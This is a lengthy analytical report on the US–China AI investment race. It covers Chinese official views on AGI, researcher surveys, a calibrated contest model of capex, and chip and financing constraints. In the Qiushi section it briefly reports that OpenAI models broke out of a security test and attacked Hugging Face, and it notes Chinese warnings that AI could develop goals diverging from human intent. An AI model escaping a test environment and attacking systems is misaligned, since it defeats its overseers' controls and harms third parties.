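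China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI. The Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which was a safe reading in 2017. But the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so Qian thinks the phrase now means AGI. Still, "explore" is a modest instruction, AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and the government's 2026 agenda still puts concrete deployment targets first. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is coming soon.

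ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate between an invented believer and sceptic shows why the same facts have supported opposite readings. The believer points out that China's top leaders called for the development of 通用人工智能 in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The sceptic replies that the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, soon explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks. The believer also cites a Bank of China programme worth a trillion yuan over five years. The sceptic answers that this is $28 billion a year, spread over everything from chips to new materials, while OpenAI's Stargate project alone was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for AGI.

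They also disagree about chips, and this matters most for a race model. The believer says that export controls stop China from building huge clusters. The sceptic says that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across small sites because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that it might not last. Part of it has not lasted, because Huawei's large site at Horinger is hard to reconcile with the claim that China builds only small clusters. The wording of the Five-Year Plan is also newer than the debate.

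Official Chinese writing in 2026 still treats AI mainly as a tool for production. Yang Jianlei argued in a party journal in June (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026)) that AI is an extension of human labour and not a new kind of mind. Yang thinks global competition is moving from ever larger models to practical use, where China has the advantage of factories, electricity and a huge market. In August Chen Zhimin described AI in *People's Daily* (*中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026)) as a "trusted tool" that must stay under human control. But Chen's list of priorities up to 2030 also includes breakthroughs in basic AI theory and advanced chips, so Beijing's interest in AI is not limited to applications.

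A country that focuses on applications may expect either large or small gains from AI. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, considers AI at least as disruptive to the world economy as the Industrial Revolution. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises the argument of Jiang Yuhao, another Chinese scholar, that the huge investment in AI has so far raised productivity mainly in software and data centres, while other industries stagnate. A Chinese planner who agreed with Di could expect a large prize without expecting AGI.

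### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later.

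Observers disagree about whether the warning signals a new policy. It comes near the end of a paragraph on more familiar dangers, such as deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The essay doesn't call for slower development, and elsewhere Qing Yuan wants AI to do more for the real economy. Some readers take it as the journal's own opinion, and some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the term for "intelligence explosion", as a looser "burst" of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s website had already published a similar warning in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Zhong Yan wrote there that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk.

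Chinese officials have also worried about AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed six risks in September, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down. The experts in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* made a similar distinction in July. One read an earlier essay in the party's theory journal as concerned with keeping human judgement and power in general, whereas Western debates concentrate on superintelligence.

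Other officials and scholars now discuss AGI as something China may have to deal with. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, wrote in November that society needs AGI, provided people can trace its actions and restrain it. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for putting safety before speed. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, a business commentary from August, reports that leading developers are turning from AGI to superintelligence but that many obstacles remain.

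In a race model, a government's fear of an intelligence explosion is evidence about when it expects very powerful AI, more than about the size of the prize for winning. A government that takes the idea seriously must give some chance to such AI arriving fairly soon, but a disaster that would hurt the winner and the loser equally doesn't make the prize larger. The *Qiushi* essay is a reason to give some weight to the Chinese government expecting an early date, but it is not enough evidence to make that date the central estimate.

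### Surveys of researchers

In the best-known comparison of American and Chinese expectations, the Chinese group expected human-level AI sooner, the reverse of the usual contrast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the results by the region where respondents took their first degree. Those from Asia thought there was an even chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. The gap was wider between the two largest national groups, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

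Counting from 2016, these forecasts give dates of about 2044 and 2092. They are now of historical interest, but they show that American researchers did not always expect AGI sooner than Chinese researchers did. They are also weaker evidence about China than they seem, because someone who studied in Beijing and worked in California counted as Chinese. Few of the respondents controlled a large budget in either country.

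Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the overall forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. Such a large shift in one year makes the forecast an unreliable basis for a parameter, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, but 2047 is still useful as the late end of a range. A new survey that separated American from Chinese researchers would help, and a survey of officials and company boards would help more, since they decide what to build.

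### What investors pay

Investors at least risk their own money, so company valuations are some evidence of what they expect. In early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion. No major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Forbes estimated DeepSeek's value at $1 billion to $10 billion, which would make OpenAI worth at least thirty times as much.

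Zhipu and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, at offer prices that valued each company at about $6.5 billion. Anthropic raised money the following month at a valuation of $380 billion, 29 times the combined value of the two Chinese companies. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading, which is hard to explain by a change in investors' expectations of AGI.

A valuation reflects beliefs about both AGI and ordinary profits. Suppose investors value a laboratory at $300 billion and its existing products justify $200 billion. The other $100 billion could reflect a 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion gain from AGI or a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion gain. If the products justify the full $300 billion, investors may not believe in AGI at all. The valuation also depends on the cost of capital. A company that will earn $15 billion a year forever is worth $300 billion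 if its cost of capital is 5 percent, but only $150 billion if it is 10 percent.

Valuations of laboratories also leave out the large firms that do much of the AI work in both countries. Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemini, for example, have no share price of their own. The figures support the conclusion that investors expect far more profit from the leading American laboratories than from the leading Chinese ones, but it would be a serious mistake to infer a prize ratio of thirty to one from them.

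Chinese investors can also change their minds quickly. In 2024, Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist, called believers in AGI delusional. A year later, after DeepSeek's success, he said the company had almost made him a believer.

### How patient each side is

Government bond yields are a natural guide to a country's discount rate, and after inflation they differ little between the United States and China. Through most of 2025, ten-year bonds yielded a little over 4 percent in the United States and under 2 percent in China, but inflation was close to 3 percent in the United States and close to zero in China. The yields therefore give little reason to think that China is more patient, which would make a distant prize worth more to it.

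Companies use higher discount rates than governments because their investments are riskier, and venture investors use higher rates still. DeepSeek's founder complained in an interview that Chinese investors wanted quick returns, which would imply a high discount rate, but this is only one person's view of those investors. State banks and state telecom operators also finance Chinese AI, and they may accept low returns for a long time.

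The evidence doesn't justify giving the two countries different rates. A rate of 3 percent, which Gan assumes for AI laboratories, is a reasonable low value. Ten percent is closer to what a large company would require, and companies do most of the spending, so it is the central value. The high value of 20 percent represents the rate for an impatient venture investor.

### Choosing the ranges

The size of the prize is the hardest parameter to estimate. To make the guesses easy to check, we express them as a share of national output, based on how much larger each country's economy would be each year if it won than if it lost. The final benefits below sum that difference over ten years, without discounting within the decade. They use rounded annual outputs of $30 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China.

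Wu's remarks give an upper value. If wages are half of output and AGI can do 80 percent of the work, then the work it can do is worth 40 percent of output. Both countries would get much of that whoever won. Gan assumes that half of the AI industry's potential gains are contested. Applying that fraction leaves 20 percent of output, or $60 trillion over ten years for the United States. This is generous because it ignores the cost of running AGI. The central value is based on a difference of 5 percent of output, and the low value on 1 percent. Both percentages and the ten-year period are judgements.

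China needs two sets of numbers because its government and its laboratories seem to expect different things. For a Chinese player focused on applications, the difference between winning and losing is set at 0.5, 2 and 5 percent of output, and the dates are the AI Plus targets of 2027, 2030 and 2035. These are targets for adoption, so they show when Beijing wants the gains, not when it privately expects them. For a Chinese player focused on AGI, the shares of output are the same as for the United States. The early and central dates are three and ten years, the two ends of the range for superintelligence. The central date is ten years because so many Chinese researchers expect AI to need experience of the physical world.

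Even with identical beliefs about AGI, the American benefit is 50% larger than the Chinese one because the American economy is larger at market exchange rates. Adjusted for purchasing power, China's economy is larger, so its benefit would be too. Part of any gap between the prizes below therefore comes from the choice of exchange rate rather than from beliefs about AI.

None of these values is based on capex, so comparing the model's predictions with actual spending can still test the model. All the dollar values were calculated for this reference. Waiting times are measured from the end of 2026, and a shorter wait means a more valuable prize.

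| Parameter | Low | Central | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Final benefit of winning AGI | $3tn | $15tn | $60tn | Low and central: judgement. High: derived from Wu's and Gan's figures, with ten years a judgement |
| Wait for the AGI prize | 1.3 years | 5 years | 20 years | Low: sourced, OpenAI's target. Central: judgement, within the range in 虎嗅网. High: sourced, the 2023 survey |
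| Discount rate | 3% | 10% | 20% | Low: sourced, Gan. Central and high: judgement |
| **China, focused on applications** | | | | |
| Final benefit of winning | $1tn | $4tn | $10tn | Judgement |
| Wait for the gains | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years | Sourced, AI Plus target years |
| Discount rate | 3% | 10% | 20% | As for the United States |
| **China, focused on AGI** | | | | |
| Final benefit of winning AGI | $2tn | $10tn | $40tn | As for the United States, scaled to Chinese output |
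| Wait for the AGI prize | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years | Low and central: ends of a sourced range, but their use for China is a judgement. High: sourced, the 2023 survey |
| Discount rate | 3% | 10% | 20% | As for the United States |

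## What the calibrated models predict

With real figures, the model can estimate either the prizes that would justify a level of spending or the spending that would follow from a set of beliefs. The results below are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. The baseline uses Tullock's rule with r = 1, equal unit costs, and Rhodium Group's 2026 totals of $800 billion for the United States and $139 billion for China.

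### The prizes that would justify the spending

Under these assumptions, each side's prize is the square of total spending divided by the other side's spending. Total spending is $939 billion, so in billions of dollars:

US prize = 939² / 139 ≈ 6,343

Chinese prize = 939² / 800 ≈ 1,102

The United States behaves as if winning were worth about $6.3 trillion more than losing, and China as if it were worth about $1.1 trillion more. The US chance of winning is 800/939, or 85 percent.

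After subtracting spending, the United States expects to gain $4.6 trillion from taking part, while China expects to gain only $24 billion. China's 15 percent chance of a $1.1 trillion prize is worth $163 billion, but it spends most of that amount to compete. If its chance fell below about 13 percent with its spending unchanged, China would expect to lose money.

These figures treat one year's spending as if it were the whole race, although a real race could last much longer. Five years at the 2026 rate would multiply both prizes by five, to about $32 trillion and $5.5 trillion, and leave their ratio and the chances of winning unchanged. (Discounting the later years' spending at 10 percent would make the multiplier about four.)

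The length of the race affects how believable the prizes are. If Americans expect AGI in five years, the prize needed to justify one year of US spending is worth $6.3 trillion today and $10.5 trillion when AGI arrives. That equals 3.5 percent of US output each year for ten years, which is below the central belief of 5 percent from the previous section. Justifying five years of spending would take 17 percent, close to the high value of 20 percent.

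If China focuses on applications and expects its gains in four years, the equivalent figures are 0.8 percent of output for one year of spending and 4 percent for five years. Both are within the 0.5 to 5 percent range chosen earlier.

### How far apart the dates would have to be

Could the two countries agree on what AGI is worth and disagree only about when it will come? At a discount rate of 10 percent, the gap in dates that produces the observed spending ratio is

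ln(800/139) / 0.10 ≈ 17.5 years.

If Americans expect AGI at the end of 2031, the Chinese would have to expect it around mid-2049. That is later than the 2047 forecast from the 2023 survey of researchers, the late end of the range for both countries. If Americans instead accept OpenAI's target of March 2028, the Chinese date moves to late 2045. This is just inside the range, but it combines one of the earliest American dates with one of the latest Chinese ones.

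A ten-year gap is easier to defend. It makes the American prize 2.7 times the Chinese one, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to be explained by the size of the prize. If the benefit of winning grows with output, the larger American economy accounts for a factor of 1.5 and leaves 1.4 unexplained. But the central dates for two AGI-focused countries are only five years apart, and a five-year gap explains a factor of 1.6.

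金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) reports that ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI staff that it could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030. Someone who thought a rival would win everything in March 2028 would have little reason to plan spending of up to $70 billion on catching up a year or two later. Zhang may therefore expect the decisive moment to come later, expect second place to be valuable, or simply want better products, and none of these requires a date as late as 2045.

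### Predicting spending from beliefs

The forward calculation starts from the beliefs in the previous section. In the central case, the United States expects a benefit of $15 trillion in five years, worth $9.1 trillion today at a 10 percent discount rate. An application-focused China expects $4 trillion in four years, worth $2.7 trillion today, so the model predicts that the United States will outspend China by 3.4 to one. An AGI-focused China expects $10 trillion in ten years, worth $3.7 trillion today, which lowers the predicted ratio to 2.5 to one.

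The observed ratio is 5.8 to one, and with other ways of counting, it falls between 4 and 7.5. Both central predictions are right about which country invests more but underestimate the gap. The table shows how the predictions change when one belief moves to either end of its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Belief that changes | US–China spending ratio if China is focused on applications | Ratio if China is focused on AGI |
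| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| American benefit, low or high | 0.7 or 13.6 | 0.5 or 9.9 |
| American wait, long or short | 0.8 or 4.9 | 0.6 or 3.6 |
| Chinese benefit, high or low | 1.4 or 13.6 | 0.6 or 12.4 |
| Chinese wait, short or long | 2.5 or 5.6 | 1.2 or 6.7 |

It is easy to find beliefs that fit. For example, raising the American benefit from $15 trillion to about $25 trillion would give exactly 5.8 against an application-focused China. But if the benefit is chosen to produce that figure, the match does not test the model.

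The model could also accommodate almost any spending ratio. With every belief at its extreme, an application-focused China could outspend the United States by 22 to one or be outspent by 130 to one. Matching the actual spending gap is therefore a very weak test. The beliefs are consistent with the gap mainly because we know so little about them. Most of that uncertainty is about the size of the benefit, which rests largely on judgement.

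The forward run casts doubt on the common argument that China spends little because it focuses on applications. According to CSIS, China's strategy rests on the belief that models built for particular commercial uses will pay off sooner than frontier models. On its own, this belief should make China spend more. If China's application gains were one year away instead of four, the predicted ratio would fall from 3.4 to 2.5. A focus on applications can explain low Chinese spending only if the gap between winning and losing is also small.

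Some evidence supports an early Chinese date. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects to recover the cost of AI computing power within three years, which is close to the four-year wait in the central case. But this is a forecast of revenue from customers, and Alibaba might earn most of that money whether or not China beats the United States.

The model also predicts each country's total spending, which can't be checked from the ratio alone. With central beliefs and an application-focused China, it predicts $1.6 trillion of American spending and $470 billion of Chinese spending over the whole race. At 2026 rates, the United States would reach its total in two years and China in a little over three. If the race lasts until the American date of 2031 and spending doesn't slow, both countries will spend more than their central beliefs justify, and the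 American excess will be larger.

### If one side changed its mind

The table starts from the backward calibration and shows what a change of belief would do if r, costs and the other side's prize stayed fixed.

| Change in belief | US prize | Chinese prize | US spending | Chinese spending | US chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6.3tn | $1.1tn | $800bn | $139bn | 85% |
| China doubles its prize | $6.3tn | $2.2tn | $1,214bn | $422bn | 74% |
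| China adopts the American prize | $6.3tn | $6.3tn | $1,586bn | $1,586bn | 50% |
| The US halves its prize | $3.2tn | $1.1tn | $607bn | $211bn | 74% |

**China doubles its prize.** If American spending stayed at $800 billion, China would raise its own from $139 billion to $528 billion. But the United States also spends more, because a closer contest makes its spending more effective. At the baseline, another $1 billion of American spending raises the US chance of winning by 0.016 percentage points. With China at $422 billion and the United States still at $800 billion, the same $1 billion would raise it by 0.028 points. The increase in American spending discourages China somewhat, and the two settle at $1,214 billion for the United States and $422 billion for China. American spending rises by $414 billion and Chinese spending by $283 billion, even though only China's prize has changed.

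A July commentary in Caixin Global recommends something like this. It calls on China to catch up urgently in AI capex, using state money and bank credit, because private firms ignore most of AI's benefits to society. In the model, the state would add those benefits to the prize that firms see. The commentary treats high American spending as a reason for China to spend more, but in the model, if beliefs don't change, more American spending is a reason for China to spend less. The advice makes sense in the model only if China's prize is larger than its firms now think. It also doesn't account for an American response, which in the model would offset much of China's extra spending.

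**China adopts the American prize.** If China's beliefs converged completely with America's, its prize would be 5.8 times as large and its spending more than eleven times as large. Together the two countries would spend $3.2 trillion, over three times the baseline, and each would have an even chance of winning. China's spending would be about 8 percent of its annual output, so this result is better read as showing the direction of change than as a forecast.

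By its own estimate, the United States would see its expected gain fall from $4.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, because it would spend twice as much for a smaller chance of winning. An American official who believes AGI will come early and be decisive therefore has a selfish reason not to persuade Beijing of it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China isn't obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. If that reflects what Chinese leaders believe, most of this extra spending is still avoidable.

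**The US halves its prize.** The United States cuts its spending by about a quarter, from $800 billion to $607 billion, and China raises its own by half, from $139 billion to $211 billion. Total spending falls from $939 billion to $818 billion. China spends more because, after the American cut, another $1 billion on top of its original $139 billion would raise its chance of winning by 0.11 percentage points, up from 0.09 at the baseline. If China held its spending at $139 billion, the United States would cut its own further, to $525 billion.

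Cuts to American spending would lower Chinese spending only if American spending were already below about $275 billion. China would drop out if the United States spent more than $1.1 trillion, the full value of the Chinese prize. American capex may get close to that soon, since several banks expect AI capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). If China's prize stayed at $1.1 trillion, China's best reply to American spending of $1 trillion would be to spend only $50 billion. Rhodium expects China to spend $193 billion, so if both forecasts are right, either China's prize must grow or the model is wrong.

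These responses depend on the success function. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) use "suppression" for cases where the leader's effort makes the trailing player's effort less effective, and "empowerment" for cases where it makes that effort more effective. They show that Tullock's rule produces suppression for every value of r. They expect suppression in a research race with strong patents, because the leader keeps what it learns. They expect empowerment if knowledge spreads through imitation and reverse engineering, because the leader's research may then help its rival's research succeed.

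The prediction that China would spend more after an American retreat comes from the choice of formula, not from evidence about China. Chinese firms learn a lot from published American research, so empowerment is a serious possibility. In that case, an American retreat could reduce Chinese spending.

Gan's calibration of a different kind of race model also supports this. When one of three labs slows to the pace they would all choose together, the others slow part of the way to that pace. The labs in Gan's model share a risk of catastrophe that grows with their speed, which gives a rival its own reason to slow down. The calculation above leaves out that risk. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works, and that rivals may not slow down when one lab does.

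### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Comparing years requires figures on the same basis, which Rhodium's American and Chinese series don't provide for 2025. The investment firm Capital Group does provide them, putting the capex of large American cloud companies at $425 billion in 2025 and $791 billion in 2026, and that of their Chinese counterparts at $57 billion and $118 billion. It adjusts for companies' different financial years and excludes government spending.

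The calibrated model turns these figures into prizes as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US spending | $425bn | $791bn | +86% |
| Chinese spending | $57bn | $118bn | +107% |
| Spending ratio | 7.5 | 6.7 | −10% |
| Implied US prize | $4.1tn | $7.0tn | +72% |
| Implied Chinese prize | $0.5tn | $1.0tn | +91% |

The ratio fell slightly, but by less than the uncertainty in the data. A real fall would mean that China's prize grew faster than America's. Capital Group's 2026 figures are estimates from July, and if Chinese spending is $106 billion instead of $118 billion, the ratio did not change. Reports of ByteDance's planned 2026 spending alone differ by $40 billion.

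Both countries' AI spending roughly doubled in one year, which within the model means that China's prize must have risen a great deal. If expectations had stayed the same and AGI had simply come a year closer, both prizes would have risen by about 10 percent, and so would both countries' spending. A rise in the American prize alone can't explain the doubling either. If China's prize had stayed at its 2025 value of $547 billion, American spending could never have passed that amount, however much Americans came to expect from AI, and Chinese spending would have fallen.

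A simpler explanation, which the model leaves out, is the supply of chips. Rhodium says that a chip shortage held back Chinese capex in 2025, when it grew by 33 percent. It also says that in 2026 supplies from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose and access to Nvidia's H200 chips seemed to ease. Chinese firms may have wanted to spend more in 2025 and been unable to. If so, the spending that followed when chips became easier to get would appear in the calibration as a change of belief.

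Price changes are also a problem for the model. Alibaba reportedly attributes part of its higher capex to more expensive chip components. In the model, a price rise that affects both sides equally makes them buy less and leaves their spending unchanged, but a real company that has already promised computing power to customers may have to spend more.

The model fits two prizes to two spending totals in each year, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 can test only assumptions added to it. Two such assumptions are that the Chinese prize is constant and that it grows only because its date is approaching, and the figures fit neither.

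### The fall in American AI shares

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October 2026, partly because investors were worried about AI spending. If the fall meant that Americans now expected less from AI, the model predicts that China would spend more. A 10 percent cut in the American prize would lower US spending by 3 percent and raise Chinese spending by nearly 8 percent.

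But American firms didn't announce cuts. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled in the same week that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. Many investors were worried about cash. Four of the five biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on investment than their operations brought in. Shareholders can doubt that a company can afford this spending and still believe the prize is huge. Chinese firms in the model respond to American spending, not share prices, so if spending plans hold, the model predicts no Chinese response.

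Chinese firms showed little sign of pulling back in the following two weeks. ByteDance was considering a second phase of its data centre at the port of Pecém in Brazil, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). 金融界 reports that this phase would be larger than a 300-megawatt project ByteDance is already building in the same state for $10 billion. The company's $70 billion plan was also in the news, but Bloomberg had reported the same figure in May, so it can't be a response to the October fall. The Brazilian expansion probably also began before the fall, because planning a data centre takes months.

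Then, on 16 November, the US government changed the conditions for Chinese firms. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Any later change in Chinese plans could be a response to this rule rather than to the share prices.

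That week, Tencent reported third-quarter capex of 81.4 billion yuan and Alibaba reported 50.5 billion, together about 9 percent more than in the second quarter. The quarter ended a month before the October fall, so these figures measure only how fast the two firms were spending before it.

Tencent expects its cash spending on capex to stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Alibaba expects to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, but may lower its long-term target for computing power and its overall investment plan. Wu blamed changes in computing policy around the world, and *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) also reports that Alibaba was worried about the effect of the American rules on its data centres abroad. In these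 reports, neither company cites American share prices as a reason for its plans.

In early December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that the three firms were moving part of their planned 2027 spending from Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. This changes what the money buys, and perhaps how much computing power each yuan provides, more than it changes total spending.

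Chinese investors were nervous too. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell to its lowest level of the year on 20 November, according to 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报* (2026). Rhodium had already warned that China's AI expansion probably depends on the stock market, because its AI firms rely heavily on selling shares. A fall in both markets could therefore reduce Chinese spending by making it more expensive to raise money, even as any drop in American expectations encouraged spending.

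Five weeks of news can't separate these effects. Chinese plans stayed steady, as the model predicts if the American prize didn't change, but we would also expect that if Chinese firms ignored American spending. A better test would need American companies to cut their capex plans while chip rules and Chinese financing stayed about the same. An increase in Chinese spending would then support the model's account of how the trailing side responds, and a decrease would count against it.

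## Explanations of the gap other than beliefs

The last section's calculation of a $1.1 trillion Chinese prize from $139 billion of Chinese spending assumes that China could have spent more and chose not to. Chinese firms may instead have run out of chips or money. The calculation also assumes that a single decision-maker sets each country's budget, but several firms compete in each country and the Chinese state steers some of the spending. Prizes and ratios below without a named source are new calculations based on Rhodium's totals for 2026.

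### Chip supply

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes how the US government partly loosened these restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if a quarter of the proceeds went to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. The H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, is two generations behind the systems Nvidia now ships to American cloud companies.

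Few H200s have reached China. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Brookings notes that Beijing limited H200 imports to favour its own chip industry after Washington relaxed its controls. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries came in August, and that each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

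Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in late October, and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Those sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, and about 7 percent of what Chinese firms spend on AI in an average quarter of 2026. Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

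Chinese firms have two other ways to get American chips. One is smuggling, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The other is renting them abroad, which the November rule described in the last section is meant to restrict. The rule also requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

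Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand at home exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Over those two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold, which offsets part of Huawei's gain.

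#### A lower bound on the Chinese prize

Expensive chips and unobtainable chips have different effects in the model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers can train models on domestic chips, but at a higher cost, partly because the software for those chips is unstable and poorly documented. This raises their price of effort, but with two players that price cancels out of the spending ratio. If the United States has 7.2 times China's computing power for 5.8 times the money, both implied prizes rise by about 18 percent, to $7.5 trillion and $1.3 trillion, but their ratio stays the same.

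A limit on quantity doesn't cancel. A country that can buy as much as it likes keeps spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar. A country at its limit has to stop while the last dollar still brings in more than that. In billions of dollars, with equal costs again, all we can infer is

Chinese prize ≥ 939² / 800 ≈ 1,102.

If China is already spending as much as it can, its spending is no evidence that it values winning less than the United States does. A Chinese prize of $6.3 trillion or $20 trillion would fit the data just as well as one of $1.1 trillion. The estimate of $6.3 trillion for the American prize still holds, because it requires only that the United States chose its best reply to Chinese spending, whatever determined that spending.

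If the two prizes were equal, the limit would also be saving the United States a lot of money. Without it, American spending would double, and the United States' expected gain would fall by about two thirds. If China's prize is only $1.1 trillion, the limit isn't holding China back and saves the United States nothing.

It is unclear how much of China's low spending comes from a limit of this kind. Huawei's order book suggests that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get at current prices, but not how many more. Rhodium Group says that trouble obtaining chips pushed Tencent's capex down in 2025, while Alibaba could make its own chips and had better access to data centres overseas. A limit that binds one firm tightly and another loosely puts the true Chinese prize above $1.1 trillion, but the national total isn't enough to work out how far above.

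Beijing's own import limits complicate the argument, since a shortage caused by Washington alone would not be evidence about Chinese beliefs. A government that expected decisive AGI within a few years would have a strong reason to accept every H200 on offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Turning some of them away to build up domestic chipmakers makes more sense for a country that expects decisive AGI later or wants a chip industry for other reasons. The part of the shortage that China imposes on itself is therefore weak evidence for the usual explanation based on beliefs.

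### Finance

Chinese firms are also short of money, though the shortage is recent. Rhodium reports that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The slowdown in household spending makes this worse, because these firms pay for AI with profits from online shopping and advertising.

AI companies' revenue from AI covers only a small share of AI investment in either country. Stan, citing Rhodium, reports that Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 percent of China's capex this year. OpenAI and Anthropic together report roughly ten times as much revenue, but that is still only about 13 percent of American data-centre investment.

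The two countries differ more in where the rest of the money comes from. Five large American technology firms raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese AI firms rely on bank loans and selling shares, and Rhodium says they have not yet turned to bonds. Selling shares has become harder. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology companies, fell 43 percent between late July and late November.

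DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the firm "simply can't afford to train the largest models". Liang is also one of the clearest believers in AGI in China, so an estimate of DeepSeek's prize based on its budget would probably be far too low. However, "can't afford" could mean either that nobody will lend DeepSeek the money, which is a financing limit, or that the largest models would not earn back what they cost, which is a judgement about the prize.

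#### Expensive money looks like a late date

If firms can't raise more money at any price, the effect is the same as a limit on chips, and $1.1 trillion is again a lower bound. If a firm faces both limits, only the tighter one matters. A firm that can buy only $10 billion of chips, for example, gains nothing from being able to borrow $20 billion.

If firms can raise money but have to pay more for it, the effect looks like a difference in beliefs. Suppose both countries expect the same benefit B in T years, and American firms pay a rate ρ for capital while Chinese firms pay a higher rate ρ′. The Chinese prize is then B e^(−ρ′T). An analyst who assumes that both sides pay ρ will conclude that China expects the prize in

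T′ = (ρ′/ρ) × T years.

Differences in discount rates can look like differences in beliefs. If American firms discount future returns at 10 percent a year and Chinese firms at 15 percent, both could expect AGI in five years and still invest differently. Calibrating a model with the 10 percent rate for both countries would then make China appear to expect AGI in seven and a half years.

Capex figures include the price of chips but not the interest on the money borrowed to buy them, so a high interest rate doesn't cancel out the way a high chip price does. A firm that pays more interest than its rival can value the prize just as highly and still report less capex.

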